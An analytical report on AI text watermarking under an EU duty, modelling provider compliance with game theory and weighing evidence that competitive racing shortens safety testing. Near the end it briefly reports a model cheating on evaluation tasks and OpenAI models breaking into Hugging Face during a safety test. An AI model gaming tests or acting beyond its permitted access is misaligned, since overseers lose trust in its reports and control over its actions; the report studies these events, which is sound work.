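### One tool for every provider

Under any of these arrangements, a reader still has to work out which company's detector to try. Indicator had to cover thirteen companies when it examined detection tools for AI images and video. Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) reports that in early December no tool could read every provider's marks.

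Google's portal comes closest. It detects Google's SynthID watermark in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Google warns on the portal's website that it "is not a general AI detector", and Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* notes that a photograph touched up with Google's AI may get the same result as an image the AI made from scratch. Google also names Apple and ElevenLabs as SynthID partners in Massin (2026), *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, but the portal did not list them when it opened.

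This approach requires rivals to adopt a competitor's watermark and rely on that competitor to report the results. Companies that don't want to depend on a competitor could keep their own watermarks and agree on a common way to receive queries. A central website would send each text to every provider and collect the answers. Providers would not have to share their watermark keys, but a journalist checking a leaked memo would send it to every AI company in the scheme.

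Publishing half of each watermark's key would avoid this, because the journalist could run all the tests on a newsroom computer. Each provider would have to disclose its public key, its detection method and how its model divides text into tokens. Milis and colleagues showed that their design also works with green lists and SynthID-Text, but did not try it with OpenAI's textGrain. Readers would also get the weaker public test, which is vulnerable to forgery.

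Either kind of shared text detector would require providers to agree on error rates, because false positives add up across providers. To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, five providers would each have to accept a limit of about 0.2%. A provider that now allows 1% would miss more of its own output under the stricter limit.

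## Predicting whether rival companies will comply

A provider that marks its output gives some customers a reason to switch to a rival that doesn't. A simple model from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how this could keep every company from marking its output and how large a penalty would be needed to change that.

### A game between two providers

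Suppose companies A and B have 100 users each, and each user brings in 1 unit of revenue a year. Suppose also that if only one company marks its output, it loses 30 users to the other, and that marking is worth 5 units to any company that does it, perhaps in goodwill from schools and governments.

| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | A gets 105, B gets 105 | A gets 75, B gets 130 |
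| A does not mark | A gets 130, B gets 75 | A gets 100, B gets 100 |

If B does not mark its output, A gets 100 by leaving its own unmarked and 75 by marking it. If B marks, A gets 130 unmarked and 105 marked. A is 25 better off not marking in either case, and so is B. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither company marks and each gets 100, although each would get 105 if both marked.

The companies could agree to mark their output, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. Rivals who deal with each other for years can sometimes keep such an agreement, because each can retaliate if the other cheats. The threat of retaliation works poorly here, because a company can't read a rival's text watermark without the rival's key or detector, and might not notice for a long time that the rival had stopped marking.

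A law can change the result by penalising companies that don't mark. If a company expects to lose P by not marking, its payoff from not marking falls to 100 − P when its rival doesn't mark and 130 − P when its rival does. Marking still brings 75 and 105 in those two cases, so it is the better choice in both once P is above 25. Both companies then mark, both get 105, and neither pays the penalty.

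The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the company's chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in five, the fine must exceed 25 ÷ 0.2 = 125, which is more than the company's annual revenue. In general, if marking alone loses L users, marking is worth b, and the chance of getting caught is q, the fine must exceed (L − b)/q. This minimum depends heavily on L.

| Users lost by marking alone | Expected penalty needed | Fine needed if the chance is one in five |
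|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | None |
| 10 | Above 5 | Above 25 |
| 30 | Above 25 | Above 125 |

Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) puts the EU's maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In the model, 3% of turnover is about 3 units. With a one-in-five chance of getting caught, a fine of that size would persuade only a company that expected to lose fewer than six users. If the true loss were 30 users, the EU's fines alone should not have persuaded any company to mark its output.

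Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now watermark text in the EU. Either they expect to lose far fewer than 30% of their users, or they fear something worse than a fine. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) suggests that a provider that never complied could lose all its customers in the EU.

### OpenAI's shelved watermark

OpenAI's behaviour before the law applied fits the model well. On 4 August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark but had not released it. According to the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), staff had argued about the project for roughly two years, torn between a commitment to transparency and the wish to attract and keep users, and the tool had been ready for about a year. If so, OpenAI had a working watermark at about the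 time it withdrew its unreliable public classifier in July 2023.

According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. It did not appear to make ChatGPT's writing worse, although opponents had worried that it would. TechSpot reported that after the story came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had the method and was still considering it while researching alternatives.

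The documents also described two surveys from April 2023, whose results the programmer Willison (2024) quotes on his blog. People around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, however, 69% thought technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and almost three in ten said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a competitor did not.

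The last answer comes closest to a real estimate of L, but treating it as a loss of 30 users in 100 is pessimistic. People who say they would use a product less might not leave it, and people often don't do what they tell a survey. If those 30 users each cut their use by a third, the loss would equal 10 users. If they cut it by a tenth, the loss would equal 3, and a company would benefit from marking even without a law.

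Willison thought OpenAI's position made commercial sense. Anyone determined to cheat could pick another model, so a watermark would put the company at a disadvantage without stopping the cheating. A commenter on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, added that other users may also have a reason to leave, such as someone who uses ChatGPT to write a good government report that readers would reject if they knew. OpenAI would lose money on both kinds of customer, but the public would benefit only if the cheats stopped cheating instead of switching to another model.

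The episode shows that OpenAI considered losing users a serious risk, but it is unknown whether they would have left, because OpenAI never released the tool. The company also had a more defensible reason to hesitate, since most of its users expected false accusations.

### Google marked text before the law required it

Google fits the model less well. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced a text watermark and plans to bring SynthID to Google's products. The Decoder reported that the watermark was in the Gemini app and website by October 2024. Google was acting voluntarily, because the EU duty did not apply until August 2026 and the companies' 2023 White House promise did not cover text. It signed the EU's Code only on 24 July 2026.

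A company facing the payoffs in the first table would not have done this. Google probably expected to lose few users, because readers can't see the watermark and Google has never let the public check Gemini's text for it. A student who used Gemini therefore ran little risk of being caught. Google may also gain more than its rivals from recognising machine-written pages, because it runs a search engine.

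Few people seem to have noticed that Google watermarks Gemini's text. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a poster who had evidently told developers that the API's text was unmarked later corrected the mistake. After checking "with the team", the poster wrote that Google watermarks text from both the API and AI Studio. The correction gives no starting date, so Google may have begun marking the API's text later than the app's.

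Google's move also weakens the defence that OpenAI was cautious because it would have been marking text alone. Google had already announced text marking by the time The Wall Street Journal published its story, so OpenAI would not have been alone for long. OpenAI still waited another two years. The model predicts this delay, because A does better unmarked even when B marks.

### Anthropic goes first under the new rule

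Anthropic was the first of the three to introduce text marking because of the EU duty. The Next Web reports that marking began on 2 August 2026 and applied worldwide, but in its 14 August post Anthropic referred to "future Claude models", with older ones to follow over several months. Many of the people who cancelled that month were therefore probably reacting to the announcement while using models that did not yet mark their text.

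Anthropic marked text outside the EU even though the law did not require it to. The company says this was because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Customers can't avoid the watermark by buying Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since Anthropic's support page says it also applies on their cloud services. By early December the page listed 19 models with text watermarks.

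The public objections varied. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, worried about data retention and people's freedom to think privately without leaving a record. Simon Smith of the health agency Klick asked if correcting a text's grammar with Claude would make it look AI-written. The software trainer John Crickett wondered whether a mark in code could complicate a copyright claim that depends on human authorship. The watermark doesn't identify users and is weak in code and in text Claude has only lightly edited, which answers much of this. But customers decide whether to stay based on what they believe, and many may have heard only that Claude would mark everything.

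The limited evidence on cancellations suggests a small effect. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence that the watermark was causing Anthropic to lose a material share of its subscribers. MIDiA Research reported on 19 August that Anthropic had seen no notable drop in usage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and it was early to tell. A cancelled subscription usually runs until the end of the paid period, so someone who cancelled on 14 August might still have been using Claude when the company checked its figures.

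Cancellations could also understate the loss, because many people use more than one service. MIDiA's survey from the second quarter of 2026 found that 50% of consumers used ChatGPT, about 40% Gemini and roughly 10% Claude, with Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot in between. These shares add up to well over 100%. Claude subscribers can use an unmarked service for an essay they don't want identified as AI-written and keep their subscription for everything else.

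Anthropic's experience also doesn't show what OpenAI would have lost by going first. ChatGPT reaches 68% of people aged 20 to 24, an age group with many students, who have a particular reason to avoid detection. Claude is popular with programmers, whose work carries a weaker mark. A company with half the market also has more customers to lose than one with a tenth of it. That could explain why OpenAI waited longest, though Google, with nearly as many users, moved first.

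### OpenAI marks where it has to

In August OpenAI had still not committed to marking text. When TechRadar asked, the company pointed to a support page that described marking every kind of content as a goal while standards and tools "continue to mature". On 5 October OpenAI announced textGrain and began introducing it in phases, reaching ChatGPT users in the EU by November.

Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that the watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. Developers can switch it on for selected models.

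OpenAI marks text where it could face a penalty and leaves it unmarked where it couldn't, which is close to the best strategy in the model for a company that wants to keep its users. If a fifth of A's users lived in the EU, marking only their text would put about 6 users at risk instead of 30, and the benefit of 5 might nearly cover the loss.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI lets developers who build on its model choose whether to switch on the watermark, so those developers also face competitive pressure not to comply. A company that sells a writing assistant built on OpenAI's model must itself comply with the EU rule, but it may gain customers if it leaves the watermark off while its competitors switch it on. A small company may also reasonably think that no inspector will ever look at it.

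| | When text marking began | Where | Duty at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | Gemini app and website, with the API confirmed later | None |
| Anthropic | August 2026, starting with new models | Worldwide | EU rule for new systems |
| OpenAI | Announced October 2026 | EU by default, optional for developers | EU rule for existing systems, due by 2 December |

### What makes it cheaper to go first

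A common deadline helps most, because it limits how long a rival can profit from staying unmarked. The EU gave existing systems until 2 December, four months after the rule took effect for new ones. Suppose A starts marking its text on the first date and B on the last, and the 30 users A loses come back once B marks too. A's loss over a third of a year is 10, and it gains about 1.7 from marking. The net loss is about 8, compared with 25 for a full year. Anthropic evidently understood this, since it told customers in an August post that watermarks would not be specific to Claude and that other major developers had signed the same Code.

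The EU could have removed even this disadvantage by setting one date for everybody. Its split timetable put the burden on any company that launched a new system in the autumn, while rivals kept selling older, unmarked ones. Világgazdaság's *Vége lehet az AI-tartalmak vadnyugati korszakának* (2026) treats 2 December as the date that mattered for all three big providers, but a company releasing a new model in August had no grace period until then. A single date would have meant either four more months of unmarked new systems or less time to adapt the old ones. The extra four months seem a small drawback if they remove the penalty on launching early.

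Shared technology also makes compliance more likely. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID watermark for images and, according to a July update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), for audio. A customer who dislikes watermarked images therefore gains little by moving from OpenAI to Google. Using a rival's tested method saves a company from developing its own. More companies are joining. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that Google's detector would soon work on content from Apple's models.

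OpenAI marked images before it had to, and had already been attaching signed metadata to them since 2024. For text, it waited for the law and then did the minimum. It faced much the same rivals in both cases, so competition alone can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that people pass off a chatbot's text as their own work more often than they do its images, so they have more to fear from a mark in text. Text watermarks are also less reliable, which gave OpenAI a technical reason to wait.

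Companies have shared their methods less for text. Anthropic adopted a version of Google's method, while OpenAI built its own and plans to release it as open source. A shared method reduces the engineering work, but each company has its own key and decides who may use its detector, so the risk of detection still differs between services. A student who wants to avoid detection, for example, would still prefer the company whose detector the school can't use.

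Providers may also want watermarks to help them keep machine-written text out of their training data. Language models learn from text collected from the web, more and more of which comes from other language models, and training on too much of that output can make a new one worse. The developer Donn Felker, quoted by The Next Web, called this a "snake eating itself" and said that marks would help companies avoid it. In the model, this added use would raise the benefit of marking above 5.

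This motive is probably not strong at present. A provider can use its own key to filter out its own text, but it needs its rivals' cooperation to filter out theirs. Anthropic gives compliance with EU law as its reason for marking. OpenAI leaves most text outside the EU unmarked, which it would be unlikely to do if it badly wanted to recognise its own output later.

### Do users care?

These arguments all assume that marking drives customers away. But it may drive away few, because most users don't care about watermarks or never hear of them. Google's experience supports this, as does the lack of visible damage at Anthropic. Even in OpenAI's survey, about 70% of users did not say they would use ChatGPT less.

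In August 2026 Google let users turn off the visible watermark on images, videos and music made with Gemini, except in countries that require one. Shivam reports in *Google now lets users remove visible watermarks from Gemini creations* that a Google vice-president said removing these marks was among the most requested changes in a survey of complaints. Google kept the invisible watermark and the metadata, which users can't switch off. Users evidently objected to the visible watermark, but there is no sign of similar objections to the invisible one.

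But a hidden text watermark can harm the user once a teacher or an employer can read it. Infostart predicts that students will notice the change most, because those who hand in a chatbot's essay and count on the teacher's software giving an inconclusive result now take a much bigger risk. LinkedIn already gives less prominence to AI content, according to MIDiA Research, and if it began using watermarks to detect that content, people who write there for professional reasons would have a strong incentive to find a service that doesn't watermark its text.

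The reply is therefore right about the present arrangement, in which companies mark text but let few people check for the mark. That does not show that a public text detector would burden them as little. A legislature that asks for both should expect companies to resist the detector much more than the mark.

OpenAI's decision to mark by default only in the EU makes part of this cost measurable. If ChatGPT use in EU countries falls behind use in similar countries outside the EU after November 2026, the difference would be a better estimate of L than a survey could give. The comparison would need to account for other changes in the EU over the same period, and OpenAI would have to share its usage figures by country. A regulator could repeat the comparison when schools gain access to the detector.

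## Judging whether racing erodes safety processes

A detection duty can delay a provider's releases as well as drive away customers. If a law held back each new model until its detector had passed a test, a company worried about a rival's launch would want that test to be short. No legislature has imposed such a condition, so the nearest evidence comes from developers' existing safety processes around a release, which include tests, reviews, reports and public commitments.

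Racing means developing or releasing AI faster than one otherwise would because a rival might get there first. Showing that it erodes safety processes requires evidence that a company skipped, shortened or withdrew a safety step, that it did so because of a rival's move or the fear of one, and that the result was worse, such as a dangerous flaw that the missing step would have caught. The first is fairly easy to document. The second is harder, because companies seldom admit that a rival made them hurry. The third is the hardest, because nobody can rerun a release with the full test to compare the results.

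### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

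Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the added risk of disaster multiplied by the team's chance of winning. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

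s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from edging ahead stays the same.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the calculation. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. If everybody knows everybody's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. When the gap is small, the runner-up could win by gambling, so the leader has to gamble too. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

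| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% for two teams to 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. When enmity and μ are both low, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

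Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this for a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m = 1 and 99% of the time if m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Publishing both states' capabilities can reveal a wide gap, which calms the race, or a narrow one, which makes it reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive.

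Their history of the atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance, and find that hidden capabilities also make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

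Being first in the commercial AI market is probably not very decisive, since the second-best chatbot still earns a great deal. If so, letting companies see how far along their rivals are should reduce the danger. A company that believes the first to build a far stronger system will take everything would conclude that seeing rivals' progress increases the danger.

### When regulating a race helps

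Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask in *To regulate or not* when a regulator should step in. In their model, developers complete a series of steps to win a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost at each step and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move r times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

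Unsafe developers finish r times as fast as safe ones but lose their winnings with probability p. When the prize is close, universal safety is therefore better for the group than universal carelessness only if p is above 1 − 1/r. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, which makes carelessness more tempting. Safe behaviour therefore spreads by itself only if p is above 1 − 1/(3r). If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, universal safety is better for the group when p is above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only when p is above 78%.

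A safety rule helps only when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, the rule does harm because the group gains more from speed than it loses from setbacks. Above it, the rule has no effect because developers are already careful. When the prize is very far off, careful developers usually do well without any rule, and forcing everyone to be careful can make the group worse off if the risk is low.

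This is a useful warning against regulating every race the same way, but it applies poorly to detection. Han and colleagues measure welfare by developers' average payoff. The lack of a detector mainly hurts teachers, patients and other readers outside the race, so a rule that lowers developers' payoffs could still be worth having.

None of these models is evidence that companies cut corners, because each assumes that precautions slow a developer down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people cut corners in a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but they built up a risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race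 lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When a participant was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the participant's odds of playing unsafe next by about 1.8. Participants who were behind also played unsafe more often, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions.

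The way participants responded to an opponent's unsafe move fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but the researchers found this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. Because every participant was in a race, the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without a competitor.

### How long outside testers get

The most cited evidence about a real company is a Financial Times report of April 2025. According to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while some testers had only days for o3. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and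 that it ran some tests on earlier versions of a model, not the version it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster.

Public documents support part of this. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect developers' and testers' published testing times, then spot-checked and corrected the results. Most of these times come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, SecureBio tests them for biological risks, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

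| Model | Release | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
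| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

Testing times dropped sharply after GPT-4o but have not fallen steadily since. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks, then fell to two. METR also had o3 for longer than the "days" reported by the Financial Times, which was evidently describing other testers. The comparison with GPT-4 is also loose, because it relies on the date when OpenAI began recruiting experts rather than the length of any one test.

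Almost all of these times are shorter than the standard the EU has since set. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which is separate from the one on marking content, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Of the tests in the table since late 2024, METR's work on GPT-5 came closest to that standard.

More recent accounts also report that outside testers get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that access had improved in some cases but that testers still got days rather than weeks. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that their time had shrunk from weeks to days (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

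There is little evidence of harm. The most concrete loss is a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 by the evaluation company Apollo Research. Apollo received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and decided against the assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic therefore released the model without one of the checks it had sought. That meant less information about the model, but nobody has shown that Apollo would have found anything dangerous.

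A person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months, according to Windows Central. A one-week test using the same methods would have missed them. Windows Central also cites a report that OpenAI sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run its tests. However, outside experts had been testing versions of GPT-4o since early March, so the rush seems to have affected the final internal checks more than the testing as a whole.

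### Missing reports and weaker promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, also called a system card, according to Longterm Wiki. This was a clear lapse in the safety process, since the public got the model without a safety report. But the missing card is little evidence of the cause. A company may publish late because a rival has just launched, or because the people writing the report haven't finished.

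OpenAI has been more open about its rivals' influence. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs before release if it could help cause severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause saying OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

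The clause, which drew criticism according to Fortune (2025), is the best documentary evidence that a leading company sees a rival's conduct as a reason to lower its own standards. But it only permits the company to lower them. A company that used the clause as written would have to tell the public, so outsiders could see both the cut and its cause. The weakness is that the company's safeguards only need to be better than the rival's. If several companies adopted the same clause, one reckless release could let all of them lower their safeguards to just above the reckless company's level.

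In the same update, OpenAI also moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework, which matters for detection. Fortune described this as turning mandatory tests for disinformation into a voluntary consideration. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. It said the framework would cover only risks that met five criteria, such as being severe and measurable. It did not cite competition, and there is no evidence that a rival caused the change.

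Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous its capabilities are. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, calls the February 2026 revision of the policy a downgrade made under competitive pressure. But the pressure may have come from a dispute with the Pentagon, which blacklisted Anthropic around then for refusing to let it use the company's technology in autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. A strong case that racing weakened the policy would need Anthropic's reasons for each change and a comparison of the old and new commitments.

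Longterm Wiki cites an independent study from August 2025 that scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored 83%. Many promises went unkept, but scores from one date can't show whether compliance was getting worse. OpenAI's high score also fits poorly with a simple claim that racing erodes safety processes, since OpenAI is at the front of the race. Large companies may be able to afford more safety staff, or they may attract enough scrutiny that breaking promises would hurt them.

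### Evidence that safety work has grown

Safety reports have become much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in the June 2024 system card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The newer card covers deployment risks and the model's honesty, and includes an analysis by a psychologist. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 such reports, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words. Companies that were simply abandoning safety work would not be writing these reports, though length is a poor measure of their quality.

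Outside testers also get deeper access than before, though not much more time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and no common rules govern what the evaluators may see or publish.

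Some companies have given up speed or capability for safety. OpenAI did so after its own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until the work met stricter security rules, and that its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold eleven days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepting slower releases.

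OpenAI gave up a lot by making these decisions in a close race, but it made them after a public embarrassment and still released GPT-6 Astra in September. The episode suggests that a serious incident can outweigh competitive pressure for a while. It doesn't show how OpenAI would behave after a long period without one.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement. A company determined to match its rivals on every test would have kept the material, though few customers choose a model for its hacking ability.

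Government action has also delayed releases. In June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after building a system to block misuse of those abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Neither company chose its delay, and each knew that the government was also holding back its main rival.

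In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. These calls suggest that the leaders care about safety. They also suggest that racing puts pressure on them, since a company that felt free to slow down alone would not need a law to make its rivals do the same.

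### Measured effects in other fields

Studies of other fields can draw on many comparable cases with an independent measure of the result, which the AI record lacks. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), studied structural biologists, who compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The field stores its results in a public database with objective measures of each structure's quality. They estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

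Less promising structures might simply be easier to solve well, so Hill and Stein also looked at research groups whose members had less to gain from publishing first. The link between promise and low quality was weaker in those groups, which is good evidence that racing itself caused some of the drop in quality. The finding applies fairly well to AI, because an AI company also has to decide when a product is good enough to release. But a scientist who comes second loses most of the credit, while an AI company that launches a month late may lose only a few customers.

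Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether drugs approved under deadline pressure had more safety problems. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration deadlines for deciding on new drugs, and approvals bunched up just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Agency officials disputed the data.

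The study is relevant to how haste affects the quality of a check, but not to whether competition causes haste, because no rival was involved. A detection law that gave a regulator thirty days to assess each detector, with approval by default on the last day, could produce the same rush.

The closest parallel to outside testing is vehicle emissions testing at garages. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, so leniency helped them keep customers.

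AI developers, like those drivers, can choose who tests them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on voluntary access from developers and "have to stay on their good side". AI evaluators have more reputation at stake than garages and publish some of their findings, so they are less likely to be openly lenient. They might still soften their wording or agree to shorter tests. If a detection law relies on private testers, someone other than the developer should choose them.

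The evidence compares as follows.

| Evidence | Cut | A rival as the cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race experiment | Many unsafe moves | Suggestive, from exploratory analysis | Built into the game |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Strong for some testers | Anonymous sources | Not shown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report | Strong | Not shown | Not shown |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Permission only | Explicit in the text | None so far |
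| Anthropic's revised policy | Reported | Asserted, with another explanation available | Not shown |
| Scores on voluntary commitments | Gaps, but no trend | Not shown | Not shown |
| Structural biology | Strong | Fairly strong | Lower quality |
| Drug-review deadlines | Rushed decisions | None, since the pressure was a deadline | More withdrawals, but disputed |
| Emissions tests | Strong | Fairly strong | Cars passed that should have failed |

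### Racing and its rival explanations

No AI case in the table is strong on all three counts, and several other causes could produce the same record. One is inexperience, since OpenAI's testers in 2022 were partly working out how to examine a model like GPT-4. Six months is therefore not a neutral baseline. A team that has tested ten models should need less time for the eleventh.

Testing periods may also get shorter because the tools are faster. OpenAI's 2025 update describes a growing set of automated tests, built because the company could now improve its models more often, with experts still examining some risks in depth. If software does in a day what took a person a month, a shorter test may be just as thorough. Outsiders can't tell much from the number of days unless a company also publishes how many tests it ran and what they could detect.

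Staff time, computing power and money also limit testing, and would do so even if only one company built AI. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to supervise access and protect secrets. Axios found that larger tests need ever more computing power and that testers often share a connection with strict usage limits. One company would have had to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each unpublished software flaw it needed for a harder cybersecurity test.

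More time would not solve everything either. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results meaningful outside the test setting. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more than any other public model it had tested in the same way, so the model's score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. Some dangers also arise before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, so a longer wait before launch would not have prevented the attack.

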